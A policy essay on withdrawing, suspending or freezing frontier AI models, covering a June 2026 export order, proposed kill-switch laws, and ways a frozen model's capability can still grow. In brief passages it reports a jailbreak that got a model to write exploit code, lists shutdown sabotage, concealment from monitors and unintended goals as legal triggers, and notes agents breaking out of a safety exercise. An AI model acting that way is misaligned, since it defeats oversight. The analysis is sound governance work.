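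Destroying a model achieves little unless the ban on training also works. A developer that still has its data, its code and enough chips can train an equivalent model again, probably in months and at lower cost than the first time. If the ban does work, though, a stored copy may be the easiest way back to a powerful model. The choice between storing and destroying models therefore depends partly on how long the ban should last. The AI researcher Gary Marcus is open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Storage suits a temporary pause because somebody expects to review the pause. Under a permanent ban, the main remaining reason to keep the weights is research.

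### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues use as an example, fits a withdrawal better than it fits the freeze they propose. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships. That November, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference by proposing that they scrap 66 ships, some still under construction. The resulting treaty capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

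With a few exceptions, the treaty required navies to sink their surplus ships, break them up or convert them into targets, rather than put them into storage. They had six months to make a ship unfit for war and eighteen to finish disposing of it. Australia sank its former flagship, the battlecruiser *Australia*, off Sydney in April 1924.

Navies soon competed in other ways. They built powerful cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, and the United States and Japan turned some unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Even so, the powers had destroyed valuable ships by agreement and stopped the battleship race for more than a decade.

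An agreement to withdraw AI models would be harder to check than one to scrap battleships. A model can be copied overnight and hidden on a hard drive, while a navy that broke its agreement needed years to build a replacement ship. Scrapping ships also saved the naval powers money, and they lost little security as long as their rivals did the same. A company or country that gives up a profitable model loses the income and the use of it, whatever its rivals do.

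The treaty also let navies keep the best ships they already had in service. Hughes had wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship and one of the world's most powerful, but Japan refused. Under the final agreement, Japan kept it, the United States completed two more battleships of similar power, and Britain could build two new ones. The navies met their limits mainly by giving up older and unfinished ships, whereas withdrawing frontier models would mean starting with the newest and strongest.

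## Ordering single models offline

Lawmakers can also leave existing models running by default and give the government the power to take one offline for cause. MIRI's draft treaty lacks such a procedure for a model whose owner has broken no rule. The United States did something close to this in June 2026, when an export order from the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours.

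### The June 2026 suspension

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for general use, and passed risky questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that find and fix software flaws.

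The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports a deadline of 90 minutes. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly. As R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out, a cloud service usually knows a customer only by an e-mail address, an internet address and a registration form. So the company switched both models off for everyone that evening and kept all its other models running.

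The order formally restricted foreigners, but it led to a withdrawal because nobody could enforce it any other way. If Anthropic had already checked every customer's passport, it could have kept serving Americans. The order also did not forbid American employees to use the models inside the company, the kind of use that most worries supporters of a ban.

The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic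 had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that exposed minor flaws.

Anthropic later tested the claim on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write the same code as Fable, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw a copy of Amazon's findings, also thought the prompts supported ordinary defensive work.

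There was still a reasonable case for acting first. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials feared foreign hackers could reach abilities Anthropic itself had considered too risky to distribute widely, the cautious course was to stop access and settle the technical argument afterwards. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), is less sympathetic to the company. He says that if a developer keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word."

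### Was it legal?

The letter cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The department had never before used either power to restrict all foreigners, and this time even users in countries like Canada lost access.

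It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

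The department's best argument in reply is probably about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Someone who asks enough questions can copy part of a model's ability without seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because export rules don't treat the release of a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work out its source code with a lot of effort. Rozenshtein is more open to the government's position. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. But that would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers.

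No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Another administration could try the same method but might well lose in court, so a government that wanted to withdraw models under a ban would be unwise to rely on it.

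### The protest and the models' return

Over the first weekend, more than 80 security leaders signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. By 16 June it had nearly 150 signatures. The signatories argued that similar abilities were available elsewhere, so the order took a tool away from people who repair software without taking much from attackers. Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian, wrote in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team had fixed, in a single release, 271 bugs found by an earlier version of Mythos.

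Krikorian's complaint about procedure matters more for a ban, because it would apply even if the model had been dangerous. The government published neither a technical finding nor a threshold that Fable had crossed. Anthropic had no set way to contest the order, and there was no independent review.

Anthropic's objection was similar. Amodei had argued earlier in June that governments should be able to block a model that outside testing showed to be unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. The company said the order met no such standard. It also suspected that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, and said that applying the same test to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments." Some supporters of a ban would welcome such a halt. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who called the order "cartoonish," speculated that people who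 fear AI might welcome the order for slowing the technology down.

The government began to ease the controls after two weeks. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable from 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order.

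It is not entirely clear what Anthropic had to do in return. Four days before the end, Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish which steps had satisfied officials. The company says it trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised to give the government earlier access to new models that advance abilities relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for official testing.

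Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. A scale like this could provide the threshold for withdrawing a model that was missing in June, but a regulator should be wary of letting developers write the scale.

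### What the suspension cost

Legion said in its lawsuit that every day without Fable disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. That may be true, but Legion had operated without the model until three days before the order, and customers still had Opus 4.8, which already answered some questions sent to Fable. The suspension shows how businesses cope with losing an upgrade, but little about how a hospital or bank would cope with losing a model it has used for two years when it has only a much weaker replacement.

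The suspension had no obvious effect on Anthropic's revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reported that annualised revenue had passed $47 billion when Fable came out, and Weiss Ratings' investor newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* reported that it was above $65 billion in July. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, which was slow growth by Anthropic's standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blames unpopular models, a strong rival from OpenAI, the season, and a rule that Anthropic must keep Fable customers' data for 30 days, but not the suspension.

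These figures can't isolate the effect of the order. Nearly all of the lost time fell in June, so any lost sales would have lowered the second-quarter figure and made third-quarter growth look better. Anthropic's share prospectus lists the order among its business risks and warns that similar orders could damage its reputation, but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports no estimate of lost sales. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has forecast the effect on investors. When the controls ended, it raised its pessimistic estimate of what Anthropic would be worth 90 days after listing from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, but its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion.

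There seems to be no public count of customers who left for rivals during the gap. Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, was also constrained. On 26 June, it announced that, at the administration's request, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. The order against Anthropic had apparently made OpenAI more cautious within two weeks.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to plan for models disappearing at short notice, perhaps by using open models they can own or by avoiding the newest models. A later withdrawal order would be harder to enforce against open models.

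Withdrawing a model is technically easy, which is the most useful finding for anyone drafting a ban. One letter to one company was enough to take two hosted models offline worldwide in an evening, and the company restored them with little trouble. Keeping them offline was harder. Although the models had been on sale for only three days, security experts, customers and a company preparing to sell shares all wanted them back. Rozenshtein thought the government also had reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

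### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government a power designed for ordering single models offline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. It covers companies that offer such a system through an API or a hosted service and that, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update both definitions annually.

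These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The contract-checking company might then use last year's model instead of losing access entirely.

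The department could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident." This means that, outside structured testing, an AI system has done one of the following:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- behaved in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and so caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
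- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After an order, the company must preserve the weights, so the model is withdrawn but not deleted. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can then go to a federal appeals court. Anthropic had no such route in June, though a company whose request fails this way gets no explanation from the department.

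The sponsors present the bill as a response to the June suspension and to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable and Mythos. But it is doubtful whether the bill would have allowed a shutdown in either case. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable when they found the jailbreak, and nobody has reported any deaths or damage from it. OpenAI's agents were in a safety exercise, and lawyers could dispute whether an agent that breaks out of a test is still part of it.

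A company that defied a shutdown order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, objects in *AI #179 Part 2* that a large developer could easily afford this if the alternative was to stop serving its model. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to about $183 million a day. The maximum fine would take roughly 11% of that, about the same as the company's adjusted operating margin, so it could wipe out its operating profit. Paying would still make sense if losing the model cost more than $20 million a day. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which is a stronger threat because executives who ignored a court would be in much more serious trouble.

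Mowshowitz also notes that because the revenue test is based on the past year, the law might not cover a new model at first, when nobody yet knows what it can do. A freeze would greatly reduce this problem because there would be few new models. Open-weight models would still be exempt, because the bill covers only systems that a company hosts.

The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill that Mowshowitz discusses in the same post, would also create an emergency shutdown power, but would give it to a new Commerce Department official. If that official didn't want to use it, nobody else could, and the states would permanently lose the right to step in.

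### Europe's power and Anthropic's proposal

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate." The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can first evaluate the model, and it may accept binding promises from the developer instead of taking the model off the market. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the act's rules on general-purpose models.

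The Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of $60 billion, the maximum would be $1.8 billion, equal to 90 days of the highest daily fine in the American bill. The Commission's authority covers only the European market, though, so a developer could withdraw a model there and still sell it everywhere else.

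On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would make withdrawing a model harder. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a section that would override some state laws, saying its wording was "not precise enough."

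After June, the company would understandably want a judge involved. But the evidence against Fable, as Anthropic described it, would have fallen far short of this standard, and it's hard to think of much evidence that would meet it before a disaster was under way. The word "imminent" is a particular problem for a ban on superintelligence, because a model that brings superintelligence a year closer may be catastrophic without posing an imminent risk on any given day.

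| Power | Status | Who decides | What must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | Lasted 18 days | Commerce Department | A national security concern about foreign access |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, July 2026 | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident |
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | A judgement that withdrawal is necessary and appropriate |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October 2026 | A court | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk |
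| ControlAI's draft bill | British bill, September 2026 | Home secretary | Among other grounds, a dangerous skill at or near a level that threatens national security |

### Could this replace a general rule?

A power over single models works best when the fault belongs to one model, such as a broken filter or a tendency to hide what it is doing, and badly when the danger comes from a level of ability that many models share. If the exploit that Fable wrote had been dangerous, the government would have needed to withdraw eight other models too, because they could also have written it, according to Anthropic's own tests. Withdrawing them all would amount to a general rule. One of those eight, Kimi K2.7, came from a developer that had openly released a version that same week.

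The American triggers also miss the danger that a ban on superintelligence is mainly meant to prevent, which is a developer using its best model to design a stronger one. A model used this way is working as intended, without sabotaging or hiding anything, so there is no incident under the Kill Switch Act. ControlAI's draft bill handles this better because one of the home secretary's powers is aimed at that risk. The recitals of the EU act also mention models that train other models as a possible systemic risk. Connor Leahy, who runs ControlAI's American branch, supports the Kill Switch Act but said that superintelligence would need more work.

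Politics is another reason not to rely on orders against single models. In June, the government acted against a company it was already fighting in court over military contracts, and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. It may have had good reasons, but nobody outside could check them. A rule that covers every model above some level of ability is much harder to use against a political enemy or waive for an ally.

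Single orders have one advantage over a general withdrawal, because they give the developer a reason to fix the problem. Anthropic produced a better filter in under three weeks because it could get its model back. If the law had banned every model of that strength regardless of its filter, the company would have had little reason to improve it.

Such a power would also be easier to use well under a freeze than it is now. When the letter arrived in June, Fable had been public for three days, and its successor was presumably already on the way. Under a freeze, the list of models would be short and nearly fixed, so regulators could spend years testing the same ones and retest them whenever somebody found a new way to use them. They would still need the authority to act before an incident, with a quick independent review afterwards.

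They would also need to be able to apply one finding to every model with the same ability. Anthropic's main argument in June was that other companies' models could do what Fable did. Under such a law, that similarity would be a reason to withdraw those models too.

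## Whether a running model can be held at a fixed capability

If regulators test a frozen model and find it safe, that finding holds only while the model can't do much more than it could when tested. An inspector can easily check that the weights haven't changed by computing a short digital fingerprint of the weight file and comparing it with the one on record, because changing even one number would change the fingerprint. But the same weights can give very different results depending on the software around them, the computing power used for each answer, and how many copies work at once.

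Researchers have known for years that a finished model can be made more capable without expensive retraining. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques for doing this and estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The models were far weaker than today's, so these figures are a poor guide to the gains now available, but all the techniques can still be used.

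### Better tools and instructions

Scaffolding lets a model act on what it writes. Without it, a model given a faulty program can only suggest a correction. Scaffolding can run the corrected program, return any error message to the model and prompt it for another correction until the program works. The contract-checking company could give its frozen model a searchable library of case law and make it review every answer twice. The model would probably then catch more bad clauses, even though its weights had not changed.

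In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent repeatedly rewrite its own scaffolding while the underlying model stayed frozen. Its score on SWE-bench, a test built from real bugs in open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. The agent started with very basic tools, so a polished commercial product would have less to gain. But the agent made the changes itself, so a shortage of engineers would not reliably keep scaffolding from improving during a freeze.

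The MIRI draft treaty leaves this route open. It lets inspectors restrict methods for creating frontier models, but its list of those methods excludes anything that does not "change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". Better prompts would therefore be lawful, and by the same logic so would most scaffolding. The draft probably makes this exclusion because inspectors cannot police what people type.

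PauseAI is more worried, and warns that some "runtime innovations", meaning better ways to run a finished model, could drastically change what existing models can do. It proposes banning their publication, using methods like those governments use against illegal pornography. This seems unlikely to work for scaffolding, which is ordinary software that thousands of companies write for themselves. A ban might slow the spread of a technique, but each company could still invent its own.

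### More computation for each answer

Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and they tend to do better when they can write more. The UK AI Security Institute measured this effect on hacking in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), which tested seven models on simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved results by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and getting them required no special skill from the person running the attack.

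The same experiment also gives some support for a freeze. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in a 32-step attack on a company network rose from 1.7 for an August 2024 model to 9.8 for a February 2026 model. Those eighteen months of new models helped far more than a tenfold increase in computation did. A freeze would block this larger source of progress. It would still allow gains from extra computation, but these were roughly logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size would require ten times as much computation as the last.

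This could change if someone finds a much better way to use computation while a model is answering. Scher and colleagues consider such a discovery a major risk to their agreement, partly because it might come with little warning. They see OpenAI's o-series, the first widely used models to reason at length, as an early sign that progress may start to depend less on huge training runs.

### Many copies at once

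The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and pick one answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that its o1 model averaged 74% with a single attempt per problem on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a second program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The method works best where a right answer is easy to recognise, as it is for a mathematics exam or a software exploit but much less so for legal advice.

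Copies can also divide a job. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead model gave research questions to several helpers. The system did 90% better than a single model on the company's internal test. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so much of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

Teams of AI agents don't always do better than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the two across several kinds of work. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every type of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. A thousand copies of a frozen model are therefore closer to a large staff than to a cleverer model, but they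 could still be dangerous if a large staff could do the harmful work.

### More and faster chips

The number of copies depends on the world's supply of chips, which has been growing very fast. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated how many AI agents all the AI chips sold to date could run. That number grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

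Agents benefit more than the raw figure suggests because, during a long task, an agent constantly consults a record of what it has already done. The chips must hold that record in memory and move it quickly. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Recent chips have improved a lot in both memory and communication.

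Suppose a company can run 1,000 copies of its best model on the day of a freeze, and its capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, the estimated rate for the whole world. It could run 4,600 copies after one year and about 21,000 after two. The model would be the same, and so would its score on any test that allowed one copy a fixed number of tokens. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, expects growth to slow. If capacity grew only as fast as raw computing power, the company could run about 6,800 copies after two years.

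Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used forecasts of memory-chip shipments for 2025 to 2027 to estimate that the hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. Working day and night, those agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Delays in building data centres could mean that these numbers are reached later.

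Better chips also make each task cheaper. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. If chips were the only cost and kept improving at that rate, the same attack with the same weights would cost about $136 after five years.

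A freeze could slow this growth by controlling chips as well as models, as the MIRI draft would, but a national law that regulated only models would not slow it. Developers would also have a strong reason to serve their old models more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that demand from agents will strain the supply of computing power, which would raise prices and push companies to look for savings in software.

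### Small training runs

A freeze that allows some retraining for repairs also allows some improvement, and a little retraining can improve a model considerably. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues further trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on 1,000 worked examples. The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, while the retrained one solved 15, or 17 when the software made it think for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

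Sixteen H100s is the largest group of chips that the MIRI draft leaves uninspected. Even at full speed, they would have performed about 2.5 × 10^19 operations in that time, 1/400 of the amount at which the draft requires approval. Any computation threshold low enough to cover a run that small would also cover a great deal of harmless work.

The frontier models of 2026 have already had far more of this kind of training, so another 26 minutes is unlikely to double their scores. But larger runs can still improve a model substantially. DeepSeek made its R1 model by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the successful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this method raised an experimental version's score on the AIME from 16% to 71%. Scher and colleagues give rounded totals of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1, which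 suggests that the additional training was well above their ceiling of 10^23. Their rule would probably have stopped DeepSeek from doing it in a single run.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The acceleration began in about April 2024, roughly when developers began to concentrate on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This timing is some evidence that post-training caused much of the industry's acceleration, but other things changed in the same years.

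A model could also be retrained in secret. The MIRI paper estimates that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, which means they could reach the 10^23 ceiling in about ten weeks without inspectors noticing. The largest models would be awkward to retrain this way because training usually needs much more memory than running does. Medium-sized open-weight models would fit in the available memory, so a freeze could not reliably hold them at their present capability.

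### Copying a model through its API

The 1,000 examples used to train s1 also show how distillation works. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected the questions, had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answers, and trained their own model to imitate the results. Anyone with access to a permitted API can do the same on a larger scale, even if the developer of the original model obeys the freeze.

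On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use distillation, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

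It is harder to say how much the Chinese companies gained. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have been catching up. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one cause among several. Both sides have a stake in the answer they give, and outsiders can't easily separate the effect of copied answers from the effect of good engineering.

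Under a freeze, distillation would mostly spread existing ability, since a copy is usually somewhat weaker than the original and the original would no longer improve. But if some copies became open-weight models, a government that later decided to withdraw the original would find its abilities on thousands of private computers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model only six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, so the gap is already small.

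The MIRI draft offers a partial defence. It counts data generation among the methods for creating frontier models, and any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors also see the training data, so they could refuse a large run that relied on another model's answers if they recognised them. Smaller runs, such as the one that produced s1, would fall below the threshold. A developer can look for customers who send suspiciously systematic questions, but a determined copier can spread the questions over many accounts. Withdrawing the hosted model would stop anyone from collecting more answers, but people could still use those they had already saved.

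### Telling use from training

The chips that serve a frozen model can also train a new one. Inspectors have to know which of the two a data centre is doing on every day of the freeze.

Training a model and running one look different from outside. When thousands of chips train a model together, they must constantly exchange enormous amounts of data. A chip that answers customers' questions needs to communicate quickly only with the few others that hold the same copy of the model. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest connecting chips with slow network cables, which would let them run models but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic, put tamper-proof cameras in the building, and ask the operator to declare every job. They would then rerun a sample of the declared jobs to check that the results matched.

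Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish training a model from running it. Most of the computation goes into having the model attempt problems, which looks like ordinary use on the chips. A company could generate millions of attempts in a data centre licensed only to serve customers, then carry out the much smaller training step somewhere else. Slow cables wouldn't prevent this, so inspectors would have to check what the answers were for.

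The methods are still immature. The MIRI researchers call the research "nascent" and think current chips probably have security holes that would let an owner defeat remote monitoring. They rely on a 2024 estimate that chips with good built-in safeguards against a covert state opponent would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since then. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, from features in the chip to protection for whistleblowers, but says many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack.

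Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues are more hopeful in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), though they too admit that some of their tools are not ready, especially those that need hardware changes. They propose chips with a built-in limit on computation, chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed, and chips that can connect only in small, fixed groups. They also list "model locking", which would use the hardware to restrict where models can be deployed. A freeze would be much easier to enforce if engineers could make chips that ran only registered weights.

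Until then, people would have to do most of the checking, and nuclear oversight offers precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and the American nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial power plant. AI data centres are expensive enough that similar monitoring would be affordable. Military sites would be a bigger problem, because the MIRI draft lets governments negotiate lighter inspection for sensitive facilities, and each side would suspect the other of hiding something in them.

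Inspectors also have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s or more, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect groups below 100 to be very difficult to find. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers evaded American export controls by moving $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At the price used in the MIRI paper, that would pay for about 96,000 H100s, enough for 6,000 groups of 16, the largest size that escapes inspection.

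Withdrawing models makes part of the inspectors' job easier, as long as owners can't reuse the same data centres for weaker models. The data centres can then be shut down, and inspectors need little skill to confirm that a building draws no power. They wouldn't need to interpret millions of private conversations or argue about whether a workload was training, though they would still need to look for hidden chips.

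### How quickly a violator could restart

Breakout time is the interval between a decision to break the ban and the creation of a superintelligence. Other countries have only that long to notice and respond, and the interval is shorter if working chips already exist.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If it ran as efficiently as MIRI assumes for small groups, it could perform 10^24 operations, the most MIRI's proposed treaty would allow in any new training run, in about 11 minutes. It could repeat the largest known training runs of 2025 in roughly four days each. These runs would take longer in practice, because it is hard to keep that many chips busy on one job. Building a superintelligence would presumably also require new research and more than one attempt. But hardware would hardly delay a government that already had such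 a data centre running.

Withdrawing models but leaving the chips in place gives a breakout time close to that of a freeze, because a government that has decided to break a treaty can turn the power back on the same day. Inspectors can easily recognize a violation when chips are supposed to be idle, since any activity counts as one, but only removing or destroying the hardware adds much delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled both its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

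They reply to people who want the longer delay that good monitoring and governments willing to enforce the rules would be enough. They do not think the extra time is clearly worth losing everything the chips could do. The treaty would gather chips into declared sites within 120 days, partly so that other countries could disable them quickly if necessary. This answer is reasonable for a small country with one or two large data centres, but less convincing for the United States or China, which own most of the chips and whose chips nobody could disable without risking a war.

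Some supporters of a pause would base its limits on breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to build what the ban prohibits. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited its uranium and centrifuges so that it would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb. A treaty on AI could likewise choose a period, perhaps two or three years, and then set limits on models and chips to match. The stronger the permitted models, the fewer chips anyone could have, because strong models speed up AI research. If someone published a much more efficient training method, the permitted models might have to become weaker, and a government that had frozen existing models might have to withdraw some of them.

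The calculation would be much rougher than for uranium, because every improvement in AI may make the next come sooner, while a pound of enriched uranium doesn't help to enrich the next pound. An estimated three years could turn out to be one year, which is a reason to aim for a longer period than inspectors think they need.

### What "fixed capability" would have to mean

A law could define a frozen model by its weights. That definition would be clear, and inspectors could enforce it at large data centres, but it would let the model's practical abilities rise through all the routes above. To hold those abilities steady, a law would also have to cover several other things.

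| What can change | A possible rule | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Serve only registered weights | Compare fingerprints and rerun sample jobs |
| Repairs | Limit total retraining over the model's life | Test the model before and after each repair |
| Scaffolding | Retest with the best scaffolding available | Scheduled tests by an independent body |
| Computation per answer | Cap the tokens spent on one task | The developer's billing records |
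| Number of copies | Cap the agents running at once | Counts of chips and power use |
| Use of answers | Forbid training other models on them | Customer monitoring and inspection of training data |

If the cap on copies were set in FLOP per second, it would miss improvements in memory and networking. A measure from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, might work better. The company replays real coding jobs and counts how many agents a system can run per megawatt while each still responds at an acceptable speed. A regulator could multiply that figure by a data centre's power supply to set a ceiling, and would have to measure again whenever the owner changed the chips or the software.

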